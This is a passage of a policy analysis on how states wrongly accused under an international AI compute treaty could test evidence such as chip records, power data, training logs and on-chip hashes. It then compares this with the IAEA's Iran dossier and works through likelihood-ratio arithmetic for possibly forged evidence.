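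### Images, shipping papers and electricity data

An examiner can use the procedure for AI-generated images to test whether a picture of a data centre is genuine, but it is harder to determine what a genuine picture proves. As Shavit points out, training a harmful model takes the same hardware as training a harmless one, and a data centre used only to answer customers' requests will look much the same. The picture is therefore evidence only of the data centre's size.

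An image of a building can help test a claim about how many chips it held. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a facility with 10,000 H100s fits into about 2,000 square metres but has to get rid of 10 MW of heat, usually through cooling towers or large chiller plants. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so one on a small building is unusual. If the accuser's image shows a plain warehouse that supposedly held 29,000 chips, the checker should ask how the heat was removed. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) notes that a state could pump the heat into a large body of water, so a missing cooling plant weakens the accusation but doesn't refute it.

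A lower cap makes false charges harder to disprove. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared set a hard limit on training, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes the lowest. On the assumptions above, a 100-day run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs about 290 chips and 0.4 MW. Facilities of that size use the same kind of air-conditioning equipment as hospitals and supermarkets. A program that searched satellite images for data centres found every one in its sample above 10 MW and missed all four below that. Koopmanschap and Barten treat this as a problem of finding hidden sites, but it also hurts innocent states, because under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP an accuser could point to almost any commercial building and satellite images could not disprove the charge.

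Shipping papers for 29,000 chips imply a payment of about $870 million, at the $30,000 per chip that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* uses as the 2023 price of an H100. A checker should look for that payment, though Wasil and colleagues warn that a buyer can hide behind shell companies.

Worldwide chip totals would not reveal a false shipment, because too many chips have no known owner. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing hardware, has traced 15.7 million of about 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the company that owns them. The alleged 29,000 chips would be less than 1% of the remaining 4.5 million.

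Serial numbers are a better check on an alleged chip delivery, because each chip has its own and can be in only one place. Inspectors can ask the accuser for the list of serial numbers, pick some at random and look for those chips. If several have been in a third country's data centre since before the alleged delivery, the papers are false. If nobody finds any of them, the question stays open. An outside body also needs to keep the chipmaker's list. Nvidia is an American company, so if the accuser is the United States, the main record of which chips exist comes from the accuser's side.

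Electricity data allow the most direct test of an alleged training run. Wasil and colleagues propose using a site's energy use to make a rough estimate of the FLOP it performed, and compare this method to economists' use of electricity figures to test China's reported growth. A 40 MW run lasting 100 days uses about 96 gigawatt-hours. The data might come from espionage, which raises the same provenance problem as stolen cables, or from the accused state's own utility, which could have changed them. Thermal satellite images or the capacity of the local substation provide a check that doesn't depend on either side's records.

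Misreading genuine data is a more likely error than accepting fabricated data. AI training draws a steady load day and night, but so do cryptocurrency mines, telephone exchanges and large cold stores. The United States has 137 known mining sites with an estimated combined capacity of 10,275 MW. A mine can quickly prove what it was doing because, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes, anyone can confirm the results of mining without repeating the work. A company that used its chips to serve customers or model the climate cannot prove it as quickly.

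### Logs, models and monitoring devices

A training log can't be authenticated by its appearance, because a language model can fake one as easily as it can fake a laboratory report. After the power calculation, a checker can ask whether the chips had arrived by the date of the log's first entry, and whether the interruptions it records match known power cuts. Shavit reports that researchers have defeated published schemes for using logs to prove that a training run took place.

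An accuser who presents a model file as evidence of a prohibited training run could have trained the model, or taken one that the accused state's companies had published and trained it further. The file could also be a real model, stolen from the accused state's laboratory, that finished training before the treaty took effect or in a run the state had declared. In that case the evidence is genuine but is presented with a false date or meaning, like most of Russia's MH17 pictures. An examiner should first compare the file with every model known to have existed before the alleged run.

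A model's high performance is weak evidence that it came from a large training run. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, and Shavit notes that nobody can yet reliably predict a model's abilities from the amount of computation used to train it. The accuser should therefore have to produce copies saved during training as well as the finished model, and say when and on which chips each one was made. An accuser with real access to the laboratory may have obtained only the finished model, so the absence of earlier copies doesn't prove forgery.

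Monitoring devices could supply the strongest evidence, but they could also incriminate an innocent state. Under Shavit's proposal, software built into each chip would occasionally store a hash of the part of the model the chip was holding. An inspector would read the hash and ask the chip's owner for the original data and the training record that produced them. An innocent owner couldn't supply the data behind a planted hash, and Shavit would treat refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt. He warns that a chipmaker might work with the owner to switch the logging off. The same access would let a chipmaker plant a false entry for the accuser.

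Inspectors can catch a planted hash by looking for others like it. In Shavit's worked example, each chip saves data once every ten days on average, so a 100-day run on 29,000 chips leaves about 290,000 hashes. If inspectors find a hash that the owner can't explain, they should check many more chips in the same hall before reporting anything, because a real run would show up on most of them. They should also compare the chip's record with readings from another supplier's device, such as a power sensor.

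### Registering chips, sites and runs before a dispute

Records are most trustworthy if they were made before the dispute, when neither side knew which ones it would later want to change. Each of the main verification proposals would create such records.

| Proposal | Records that would exist before a charge | What it offers a wrongly accused state |
|---|---|---|
| Shavit | Hashes stored on chips, hashed training records, a directory of chip owners | Tests that should accept a genuine record with high probability |
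| Wasil and colleagues | Customs data, inspectors' lists of chips, tracked chip locations | Little; they assume a party that hides and leave disputes to later work |
| *Verifying International Agreements on AI* | Declarations of large clusters and their use, custody records for chips, data from jointly vetted devices | Attention to false alarms, and a series of steps for ambiguous findings |
| Koopmanschap and Barten | Chip tracking from the factory, declarations when a state joins | Little; they leave aside how states would settle disputes |

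Inspectors could catch large training runs by examining a small sample of chips. Shavit calculated that, for a 90% chance of catching a run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP within 30 days of its end, they would have to examine about 60 chips a year from an owner with 100,000 chips and about 6,000 a year from one with 10 million. He estimated that about 232 inspectors could cover the whole world for runs of about 10²⁵ FLOP, fewer than the IAEA's 280. These estimates assume that the chips have the logging features, which many chips already sold lack.

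Most of the advanced verification technology is not ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that on-chip metering, cryptographic proof of training and checks that preserve secrecy are not yet good enough for governance. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* expects determined states to get around the technical layers until research advances. A register of chips and sites needs far less technology. Koopmanschap and Barten think that states could track new chips because one company, TSMC, makes almost all the advanced ones, and only three firms make the memory they need. Tracking existing chips would depend on honest declarations.

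Registration helps an innocent state mainly by giving it an alibi. A hash filed on the day a run starts authenticates the plan for that run, but a secret run would have no filed hash, so its absence doesn't show whether the accuser's log is genuine. The accused state can, however, show that its chips were busy with other work. Suppose it has registered 100,000 H100-class chips and can account for 95% of their time during the 100 days in question. The remaining 5% equals 5,000 chips working throughout, too few for the alleged run, which needed 29,000. The accuser then has to claim that the state had unregistered chips, which production records can help to test.

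The more chips a state has, the harder it is to disprove a fabricated claim that it used some of them for a prohibited training run. Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million chips to China that it could not trace to a particular company. A state with that many H100-class chips would have to account for more than 97% of their time to rule out a run on 29,000 of them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* predicts that devices measuring chips from outside will have significant margins of error, so the states with the most chips would need better evidence than power readings.

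### What the proposals leave open for a framed state

The proposals address the fear that a state will cheat in secret, and some of their sensible precautions against cheating would make things harder for a framed state.

Shavit suggests that inspectors keep a secret set of tests for false training records, much as the IAEA does not disclose all its methods. Secrecy makes the tests harder to evade, but a state can't challenge the result of a test it has never seen. A reasonable compromise would be to let a secret test trigger an inspection but not support a finding of violation.

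Fabricated evidence could also exploit the response to ambiguous evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists five responses: a request for clarification, a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, a pause of the accused state's computing clusters, and partial penalties. A pause could be very expensive, so a fake that triggered one would do damage even if it were exposed within a few weeks. Inspectors can do the power calculation in an afternoon, and they should do it and ask for serial numbers before anyone demands a pause.

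Privacy rules create a third difficulty. The same paper suggests that developers might keep usage data for only a short period, perhaps days, to protect customers. Accusations usually come much later, when the data would probably be gone. Hashes, power readings and lists of chips reveal less than the usage data and take up little space, so an inspectorate could ask states to keep them for years.

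A prohibited training run can also be real but not the accused state's own, because a foreign customer might have rented chips in that state's data centres to do it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests judging responsibility by whether the violation was reported, since a cloud company or government that fails to report one may be complicit. But an honest company may have missed the violation, so records of who rented the chips and who paid for them are fairer evidence.

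A treaty might restrict research as well as large training runs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how governments could check compliance with such a rule but leaves open which research the rule should cover. Testing research ideas takes chips, but often far fewer than a full training run. A charge of forbidden research would therefore rest mainly on messages and testimony, and the accused state could seldom refute it with a calculation.

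### Can an innocent state clear itself without giving up its secrets?

Monitoring thorough enough to clear an innocent state may also expose its secrets, a trade-off that *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) describes in general terms. Inspectors may need access to data centres and code, and how much intrusion a state accepts will depend partly on how dangerous it thinks the technology is. The risk to secrets is a stronger objection in a dispute, because a state that wanted to look inside a rival's laboratory could forge a charge to get inspectors admitted.

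The best reply is that a state can disprove many false charges without letting anyone see its files. For the 20 MW site, a trustworthy figure for the site's power supply would be enough, and a search for chips would expose false shipping papers. Sharing a data centre's location could help an enemy target it, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. This reply works best when the accuser has named a site and a date. An innocent state should therefore insist on both, and an inspectorate should be slow to act on a charge that gives neither.

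For harder cases, Shavit and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* propose a trusted cluster, a small set of computers in a sealed place. The inspectors supply and run the machines, while the accused state controls the room and everything that leaves it. The state brings in its training records, which must match the hashes it filed earlier. Software then reruns randomly chosen parts of the training, checks the result against the treaty's limits and reports only yes or no. A one-word answer reveals almost nothing, whereas a few thousand characters might reveal a valuable method and terabytes could contain a whole model.

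No treaty has such a cluster yet. Schemes for proving a training run have been defeated, which is a reason not to treat the cluster's results as final. The cluster can also clear only the runs that a state submits, so the chip register is still needed to show that the state had no spare capacity for another.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that physical inspection can often substitute for technical methods that don't exist yet. Relying on inspection makes an agreement possible sooner, but inspectors remember what they see. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests having citizens of third countries conduct the interviews, which would reduce the accuser's access to whatever the interviewers learn.

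Shavit and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* would both let inspectors treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, and the second paper cites nuclear practice. This seems too harsh when inspectors ask to see a company's weights and no trusted cluster is available, because an innocent state would also have an excellent reason to refuse. Such a refusal should count as weaker evidence of guilt than Syria's refusal to let inspectors sample the rubble at Dair Alzour. A state has much less excuse for refusing to let inspectors read an electricity meter or count chips.

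## When the accused state says genuine evidence is forged

An accused state can also say that the evidence against it is forged, which is sometimes true, as with the Niger papers. Iran has said since 2008 that documents describing work on a nuclear weapon are forged. The dispute has lasted so long partly because Iran could not see all of the evidence.

### The "alleged studies" and Iran's reply

In 2005 the IAEA learned of a collection of papers held by a member state, which press reports identified as the United States. The fullest official account is the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2011). The agency called the collection the "alleged studies documentation". It ran to more than a thousand pages of letters, reports, slides, videos and engineering drawings, mostly about work in 2002 and 2003, and covered three subjects:

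- making "green salt", a uranium compound, apparently for a secret enrichment programme;
- testing high explosives, including fast detonators of a kind that can set off a nuclear bomb;
- redesigning the nose of Iran's Shahab-3 missile to hold a new payload.

Between February and May 2008 the IAEA showed Iran some of this material. Iran replied with a 117-page assessment that confirmed some names of people, places and organisations but called the documents "forged" and the data "fabricated", mainly because of their form and format.

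The journalist Gareth Porter made the case for Iran in a 2009 article republished by Common Dreams. Iran's ambassador told him that the supposedly top-secret papers had no security markings and that letters from defence officials had no government seals. An unnamed senior IAEA official agreed about the markings but said it was "not a killer argument", since the states that supplied the papers might have removed them. The official's answers implied that the IAEA had not asked those states about this.

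Porter's best example is a May 2003 letter from an engineering firm to Kimia Maadan, a company that the papers linked to the green salt project. The IAEA's copy had handwritten notes naming people from the alleged studies, but Iran produced an original without notes. The official suggested that Iran had whited out the notes, or that the sender had kept a second original and somebody had written on that one. Asking the firm might have settled the matter, but Porter found no indication that the IAEA had done so.

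He also cited a *Washington Post* report that simulations at Sandia found that none of the missile designs would have worked. This is weak evidence either way, because real engineers also draw up designs that fail.

In November 2012, the Associated Press published a separate item, a graph that supposedly came from Iranian calculations of a nuclear explosion. Two physicists wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that its curves for power and energy disagreed by a factor of nearly a million, and suggested sloppy work or a hoax. The error made the graph nearly worthless as proof of competent bomb design, but it is weaker evidence of forgery than the wrong weekday in the Niger papers, because scientists often mix up units in drafts, while an office seldom gets the day of its own meeting wrong.

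### How the IAEA judged credibility

The IAEA questioned the state that had supplied the papers about its sources and forensic tests, then compared their contents with other information. It did not claim to have authenticated the papers by examining originals. The other information included records of purchases, travel and payments from more than ten states, satellite images, and the agency's own inspections and interviews, including one with a member of the smuggling network that had sold nuclear technology to Iran. The agency also confirmed in three ways that a foreign explosives expert had worked in Iran from about 1996 to 2002. Iran later acknowledged his stay but said he had been helping to make tiny industrial diamonds.

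In November 2011 the agency judged the information "overall, credible". It said that Iran had done work relevant to a nuclear bomb under a structured programme before the end of 2003, and that some of this work might still be going on.

Outsiders can't tell how many of the ten states had independent sources, and the three CIA reports on Niger all relied on one foreign service. The IAEA's own interviews and inspections therefore deserve more weight than the number of states. It also stressed that the papers were technically complex and consistent with one another, and that they included routine working letters. In 2005 that was fair evidence that they were genuine, but it would carry much less weight for a collection that surfaced today, because a language model can keep a thousand pages consistent.

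By the time the IAEA issued its *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015), inspectors had checked two parts of the account on site.

The first was a set of three workshops that, according to the papers, had made parts for the missile project. In the autumn of 2015 Iran showed the agency videos of all three, and inspectors visited the two still operating. The workshops' features matched the papers, which shows only that whoever wrote the papers knew the workshops.

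The second was a building at the Parchin military site where Iran had allegedly installed a large steel chamber for explosive tests. Iran said the building had always been used to store chemicals for making explosives. Samples from it contained no trace of such chemicals. Iran disputed the agency's satellite images by showing an aerial photograph of its own, so the agency obtained new images from several suppliers. The new images supported the earlier signs of a large cylinder there in the summer of 2000. The agency asked for access in February 2012 but got it only in September 2015, after Iran had renovated the building, demolished five structures nearby and scraped the ground. The renovation may have removed traces that would have supported Iran's account as well as traces that would have refuted it.

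The agency concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort before the end of 2003, that some activities had continued afterwards, and that none had gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and acquiring certain skills. It had no credible signs of such work after 2009. It judged one indicator of work on a neutron source to be weaker than it had thought, and corrected the location of an explosive test from "the region of" Marivan to a place called "Marivan". On two of its twelve topics, preparations for a nuclear test and the warhead's firing system, it had received no new information since 2011.

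### The archive of 2018 and the sceptics' remaining case

In January 2018 Israeli agents broke into a warehouse in Tehran and took what Israel described as 55,000 pages and another 55,000 files on discs. Iran called the archive a fake. A Harvard group that saw some of the papers in Israel a year later thought they were authentic, and concluded that Iran's nuclear weapons work before 2003 had gone further than outsiders had known. Israel is Iran's enemy and chose what visitors saw, so the group's opinion alone would not be strong evidence that the archive is genuine.

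The archive mattered more because it gave inspectors places to visit. The IAEA followed leads from Israel, some of them from the archive, and found particles of processed uranium at sites that Iran had never declared. Iran raised the possibility of sabotage. In May 2025 the agency concluded that three undeclared sites in and around Tehran had been part of a structured nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s. On 12 June its Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, and Israel attacked Iran the next day.

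These findings make it hard to deny that a programme existed, but the sceptics still have a case about individual papers. No government has published a forensic examination of the original files that outsiders could repeat. Nobody has publicly explained the notes on the Kimia Maadan letter. The IAEA also judged the green salt process "technically flawed and of low quality" compared with what Iran already had in its declared programme. A forger who knew little about the declared programme could have produced such a process, but so could a military team that worked apart from the civilian engineers.

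As of 2026, the collection most likely described a real programme, though some items in it may have been altered or mistaken. The war that began on 28 February has probably made it harder to find out which ones, if any.

### Answering evidence that the accused can't see

A state accused on the basis of a secret document can't compare the document with its own files, test its paper or metadata, or question its supposed author. It can only deny the charge in general terms, which sounds evasive even when the denial is true. Iran's position was a little better, because it saw some of the papers. But the most damaging claim was that the uranium and missile projects were connected, and the IAEA could not demonstrate this link to Iran in May 2008. The agency received documents establishing the link only later.

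An accuser may also keep evidence secret for honest reasons, to protect the source and to keep a guilty state from learning which places to clean. At Parchin, years of building work began after the IAEA had named the location it wanted to see.

The IAEA's best answer was to question Iran about the substance without handing over every source. Ten rounds of talks in 2012 and 2013 produced nothing, but a timetable agreed in July 2015 worked better:

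1. Iran sent written explanations and documents by 15 August.
2. The agency replied on 8 September with questions on each of the twelve topics, listing the original signs of weapons work, what it had learned since 2011 and what it still wanted to know.
3. Experts met in Iran during September and October, and inspectors visited particular places.
4. The two sides held a final meeting on 24 November, before the agency published its conclusions.

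Iran's answers could then be checked like any other evidence. Iran said that it had developed the fast detonators to prevent accidents, and listed five accidents. The agency found that their dates did not fit and that they were unrelated to the detonator programme. Iran listed six more, at least one of which did not seem to involve a detonator. Iran also refused to discuss details of some explosives modelling, saying that they had conventional military uses. That reason could have been genuine, but the agency could not tell from questions alone.

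### The liar's dividend

The liar's dividend is the advantage a guilty party gains by calling genuine evidence fake when fakes are known to be common. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron introduced the term in 2018, with deepfakes in mind.

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested the idea on 15,287 American adults in five experiments between February 2021 and November 2022. Most participants read about a real scandal in which one of four former politicians had said something offensive or embarrassing, and some watched a video of it. Depending on the experiment, the politician then stayed silent, apologised, simply denied it, or falsely called the story or video fake. The false claims either stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more or blamed political opponents.

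| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| False claim against silence, written story | Support rose by about 0.2 standard deviations, a modest gain; in the first experiment opponents fell from 44% to between 32% and 34% |
| False claim against silence, video | No clear gain in three of four tests; a gain of 0.14 in the fourth, from blaming opponents |
| False claim against an apology, written story | A gain of 0.10 |
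| False claim against a simple denial, written story | No statistically clear difference |

In the last experiment, which asked most directly about belief, 44% of those who saw no response believed that the politician had made the remark, compared with 35% or 36% of those who saw a false claim. AI may not explain the whole effect, since an ordinary denial may work about as well (see the fourth row of the table). In further work, the same team found that a fact-check can eliminate the gain.

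Video may offer less protection than these results suggest. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, showed 182 people in Germany, most of them students, a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring a speech, along with a claim that the politician was drunk. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, the two politicians averaged 4.39 and 4.07 when they called the clip a deepfake, and 2.97 and 3.01 when they apologised. Viewers who read the deepfake claim were also more likely to think the clip was manipulated. But the experiment did not test silence or a simple denial. An apology admits the drunkenness, so part of the gap may be because apologising lowered the ratings.

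These results carry over to states only in part. False claims worked best against written evidence in the American experiments, and much of the evidence in compliance disputes is written. The German result suggests that foreigners with no party loyalty can be swayed too. But the participants saw one denial and no rebuttal, while a government on the IAEA's Board hears from inspectors and can ask its own experts. Political loyalty probably matters more to such a government than to a survey participant. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examined comments on an AI-generated recording of Sudan's army chief. Only 10.3% of them mentioned the use of AI, and most people who distrusted the recording did so because it clashed with their politics.

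A forgery claim may also help the accused state even if others don't believe it. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), a paper on the International Criminal Court, argues that a claim of fabrication can have procedural value even if it doesn't persuade the judges. In a compliance dispute, such a claim could delay a vote for months or give an ally an excuse to abstain. No experiment has measured either effect.

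### Real pictures called fake in recent wars

On 13 June 2025, when Israel began bombing Iran, people in Tehran posted large numbers of genuine pictures. According to Factnameh's *The First AI War*, an analysis by Iranian fact-checkers based in Canada, some users claimed that a photograph of a corpse in rubble, taken in Tehran, was from Syria. Another authentic post, a video, showed a strike throwing cars into the air on a busy street, and many users dismissed it as AI-generated propaganda for the Iranian government.

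*Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) describes a similar case. American strikes hit a school in Minab on 28 February 2026, and Iranian authorities reported about 170 deaths. Iran's foreign minister then posted a photograph of rows of small graves. Some opposition accounts abroad called it AI-generated, but later checks confirmed that it was authentic. For decades, Iran had dismissed evidence against itself as foreign fabrication, which probably made its own evidence easier to doubt.

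In these cases, hostile or distrustful strangers called the evidence fake first, so the accused government did not have to. In May 2025 a video showed Palestinians cheering at an American-backed aid site in Gaza, and many people said it was AI-generated. The forensic expert Hany Farid found no sign that it was. Alimardani and Rigot argue that the footage was authentic but falsely suggested that Palestinians welcomed the operation.

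The most worrying trick for an inspectorate is to discredit genuine evidence by circulating an altered copy. In April 2024, unknown people used AI to add a third leg to an injured man in a genuine photograph from a Gaza hospital, and the altered version circulated as proof that pictures of Palestinian victims were AI-generated. An accused state could do the same with a leaked document by spreading a clumsily altered copy and then pointing out its mistakes. Inspectors should therefore test the copy they received and publish its hash, so that anyone can check whether a criticism concerns the same file.

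### What a claim of forgery should have to include

An unsupported claim of forgery should carry no weight, in line with the American draft rule on deepfakes. A claim starts to count when the accused state identifies the item it says is forged and supports the claim with something others can examine.

| What the state can offer | Iran's example | How much it should count |
|---|---|---|
| The genuine version | The Kimia Maadan letter without notes | A good deal, if the firm that sent it has a matching copy |
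| An inconsistency others can check | Missing markings and seals | Little, until somebody compares genuine letters from the same offices and years |
| Access to the site | Parchin, three and a half years after the request | Very little, because of the building work |

Each kind of support for a forgery claim needs its own check. The state could have doctored its "genuine version", so a copy held by somebody else, or a hash filed before the dispute, is much stronger evidence. A laboratory accused on the basis of an altered training log could resolve that item in minutes if it had registered the original log's hash when the log was made. An inconsistency supports the claim only if a genuine document would be unlikely to contain it. If the state offers access, it has to grant it before rebuilding anything.

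A state can meet this standard only for evidence it has seen. If the accuser won't let inspectors show an item to the accused state, the lack of a detailed rebuttal shouldn't count against that state. The item, like the result of a secret test, should justify questions or a visit but no more. A claim that meets the standard should be investigated, though investigators may still reject it, as they rejected the claim that the attack on Douma was staged.

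If the forgery claim succeeds, the inspectorate should recheck everything else from the same supplier. Proof that someone had forged the notes on the Kimia Maadan letter would weaken the other papers from the government that supplied it, but not the evidence from uranium particles, which the IAEA's own inspectors collected.

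## Which evidence is hardest to forge, and how to combine it

The uranium particles in the Iran case were stronger evidence than the documents because fewer parties could have faked them. An examiner can ask who could have faked any piece of evidence before anyone exposes a forgery.

### Five tests

1. Did the accuser ever have sole control of the item? If so, one government could have faked it without help.
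2. How many independent parties would have to collude? Each extra party may refuse, blunder or talk.
3. Must the forger produce a physical quantity, such as enriched uranium, a tremor or the heat of a data centre? That costs money and usually requires access to a place.
4. Can a third party observe it again? A fake then has to survive a check that the forger doesn't control.
5. Was it signed when recorded? Anyone who lacks the key then can't change it unnoticed.

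The table puts the evidence that is easiest to forge first.

| Evidence | Accuser in sole control? | Who would have to take part | Physical quantity? | Observable again? | Signed when recorded? | Case that shows its weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous document | Often | One forger | No | No | Rarely | The Niger papers |
| Testimony | Often | One fabricator | No | Only if others may question the source | No | Curveball |
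| Image released by a state | Yes | That state's own staff | No | If another satellite passed over | Seldom, and with the state's own key | Russia's MH17 slides |
| Third party's image | No, if the buyer deals with the operator | The operator, or people who stage the scene | Only to stage the scene | Yes, while operators keep selling | Seldom | The Gulf in March 2026, when companies held back pictures |
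| Sample under custody | No, once inspectors collect it | Inspectors and two laboratories, or one person who plants it first | Yes | Yes, from the reserve portions | No, sealed instead | Douma, where inspectors began two weeks late |
| Signed sensor data | No, if each side adds a signing unit | Every party with a unit, or people who deceive the sensor | Only to deceive the sensor | Often, by other sensors | Yes | The Nikon camera that signed an AI-generated picture |
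| On-site inspection | No, if inspectors choose where to go | The inspectors, or a crew to dress the site | Yes | Yes, on a return visit | Inspectors can sign their records | Parchin, which Iran rebuilt before inspectors got in |

An item keeps its rank only if the conditions in its row hold. Signed data from a sensor are no better than an image the accuser released if the accuser made the sensor's key. Samples that strangers hand to inspectors initially rank with testimony, as does a tour on which the accuser picks the stops, like the one the scientific commission took in 1952.

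Whether the accuser alone controls the evidence matters most, because an accuser with sole control can sign a fake with its own key and can often make sure that nobody sees the object again. A signature on its own matters least, because it shows only that somebody with the key signed the data.

### What generative AI has moved

Anonymous documents and state-released images were already among the easiest evidence in the table to forge, and generative AI has made forging both easier. It has had less effect on testimony, because a fabricator can learn the engineering from a language model but will get little help from it when an interviewer asks in person about unpublished events at the site.

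The evidence in the last four rows of the table has hardly become easier to forge, because an image generator can't add a picture to a satellite company's archive, put uranium on a wall or fill a hall with chips. Only the accompanying paperwork has become easier to fake, so a laboratory report without a sample belongs in the first row.

### The arithmetic of a single item

The ranking shows how easily someone could fake an item, but not how far the item should change anybody's mind. The likelihood ratio measures that. Fenton and Neil (2021), in *Calculating the Likelihood Ratio for Multiple Pieces of Evidence*, define it as the probability of the evidence if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. For a compliance charge it is

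**likelihood ratio = p / (e + f)**

where p is the chance of seeing the evidence if the violation happened. The other two letters cover the case where there was no violation: e is the chance that innocent error produced the evidence, and f is the chance that someone forged it and was not caught.

The formula adapts one for criminal trials from Thompson, Taroni and Aitken (2003), *How the Probability of a False Positive Affects the Value of DNA Evidence*. In their version, e is the chance that two people share a DNA profile, and f is the chance that a laboratory reports a match by mistake. They subtract e × f to avoid counting cases where both happen twice, which makes almost no difference here.

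Suppose p = 0.8 and e = 0.001. With no risk of forgery, the ratio is 0.8 / 0.001 = 800. A forgery risk of f = 0.02 lowers it to 0.8 / 0.021, or about 38.

Multiplying the odds before the evidence by the likelihood ratio gives the odds after it. A 5% prior means odds of 1 to 19. A ratio of 800 raises those odds to about 42 to 1, or 98%, while a ratio of 38 raises them to 2 to 1, or 67%. The table shows the results for other values.

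| Chance of an uncaught forgery (f) | Likelihood ratio | Belief from a 1% prior | From 5% | From 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 89% | 98% | over 99% |
| 0.001 | 400 | 80% | 95% | 99% |
| 0.02 | 38 | 28% | 67% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 8 | 7% | 29% | 66% |

Once f is much larger than e, a better instrument barely raises the ratio. With f at 0.02, cutting e from 0.001 to zero raises it only from 38 to 40. Similarly, if a DNA laboratory wrongly reports a match once in a thousand times, the ratio is about 1,000, even if only one unrelated person in a billion would match by coincidence.

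If f is 2%, there is a 2% chance that such a forgery would turn up if the accused state were innocent. People often misread this as a 2% chance that the charge rests on a forgery. Thompson, Taroni and Aitken call the equivalent mistake about DNA the false positive fallacy. In the example with a 5% prior, the chance that the state is innocent is 33% after the evidence has turned up.

Evidence can be very hard to forge and still weak. The chlorine compounds at Douma could also have come from bleach. Suppose, for illustration, that such traces would appear after 90% of chlorine attacks and in 30% of ordinary buildings. Finding them would then only triple the odds of an attack (a likelihood ratio of 3), even if forgery were impossible. This is why the critics wanted background levels from unaffected buildings.

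### When several items share a source

Likelihood ratios can be multiplied only if the pieces of evidence are independent. Three independent reports with a ratio of 5 each combine to 125, which raises a 5% prior probability to 87%. If all three repeat one source, as the CIA's three reports on Niger did, the combined ratio stays at 5 and the probability rises only to 21%. In Nicaragua's case against the United States, the International Court of Justice (1986) likewise held that press reports from a single source, however numerous, have no more value as evidence than that source.

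Usually nobody knows whether the sources are separate, and even a small doubt about this can greatly weaken the combined evidence. Suppose each report had a 50% chance of appearing if the violation happened and a 10% chance if it didn't, which would give a ratio of 5. If there is a one in ten chance that all three reports came from one source, belief that the violation happened falls from 87% to 44%.

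Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found that more agreement can make a conclusion less likely. In their example of a fair police line-up, a witness picks a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. In a biased line-up, where the suspect stands out, a witness picks the suspect 90% of the time, whether or not the suspect is guilty. If 1% of line-ups are biased and the suspect is as likely to be guilty as not, the probability of guilt is about 94% when three witnesses all pick the suspect, which is the highest it can get with any number of unanimous witnesses. With ten, it falls to about 59%, because ten witnesses at a fair line-up would seldom all agree, so the line-up was probably biased.

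An intelligence officer who hears the same story from five defectors has a similar problem, especially if one exile group introduced them. Separate honest witnesses normally disagree over some details, so the contradictions between the two Soviet officials' accounts of the staged sites in North Korea helped the case for authenticity.

Evidence from a single supplier can also prove only so much. If the chance f that a government forged its whole dossier and got away with it is 2%, the dossier's likelihood ratio can't exceed 1 / 0.02 = 50, however long it is. That would raise a 5% prior to 72% at most. A larger dossier used to lower f by giving a forger more chances to make a mistake, but AI has removed much of that effect.

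Several weak pieces of evidence from separate sources can be stronger together than one impressive piece. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probability in forensics, compares one item with a likelihood ratio of ten billion to ten independent items with a ratio of 10 each, which multiply to the same figure. If each item has a 1% chance of being a lie, the single item's ratio falls to about 100, while the ten together still give nearly four billion. This holds only if ten different people would have to lie independently.

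### Estimating f when a rival gains

A workable estimate of f is the chance that somebody would try to forge this kind of evidence against an innocent state, multiplied by the chance that the fake would get past the checks. If a rival would try one time in ten and one attempt in five would succeed, f is 0.02.

Motive affects the first part, the chance that someone tries to forge evidence. A rival that wants sanctions or a war might try one time in two, which raises f to 0.1 and lowers belief from 67% to 29%. The estimate has to include everyone who gains, such as exiles or sellers of secrets, as well as the government that presents the item. But a rival also gains from true charges, so its motive lowers the weight of its evidence but doesn't show that the charge is false.

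The five tests and the examiner's own checks belong in the second part. Suppose f would be 0.1 without any checks. A check that catches 80% of forgeries and passes nearly all genuine items lowers f to 0.02. If AI lets forgers avoid most of the mistakes the check detects, so that it catches only 20% of forgeries, f is 0.08. Belief then drops from 67% to 34%, even though the document and the examiner's verdict have not changed.

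The share of leaked documents that are forged is hard to estimate from history, because the American counts of Soviet forgeries include only the detected ones, and nobody counted the genuine leaks from the same years.

Courts reach similar judgements without numbers. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice gave most credence to witnesses with nothing to gain or lose, and to statements a party made against its own interest. Nobody has much reason to forge such evidence, so f is small. The court treated other testimony from ministers on both sides "with great reserve". It also considered whether it was reading a statement in the speaker's own language or in translation, a check that would have been useful with Curveball's interviews.

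### The objection that the numbers are guesses

Nobody has measured f for a forged cable or a planted sample. Even for DNA laboratories, which handle thousands of cases, Thompson, Taroni and Aitken reported estimates of the false-match rate ranging from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. The tests that might have narrowed this range were seldom blind and may have used easier samples than those in real cases. An analyst who wants a guilty verdict can also choose a small f and present the result as an objective calculation.

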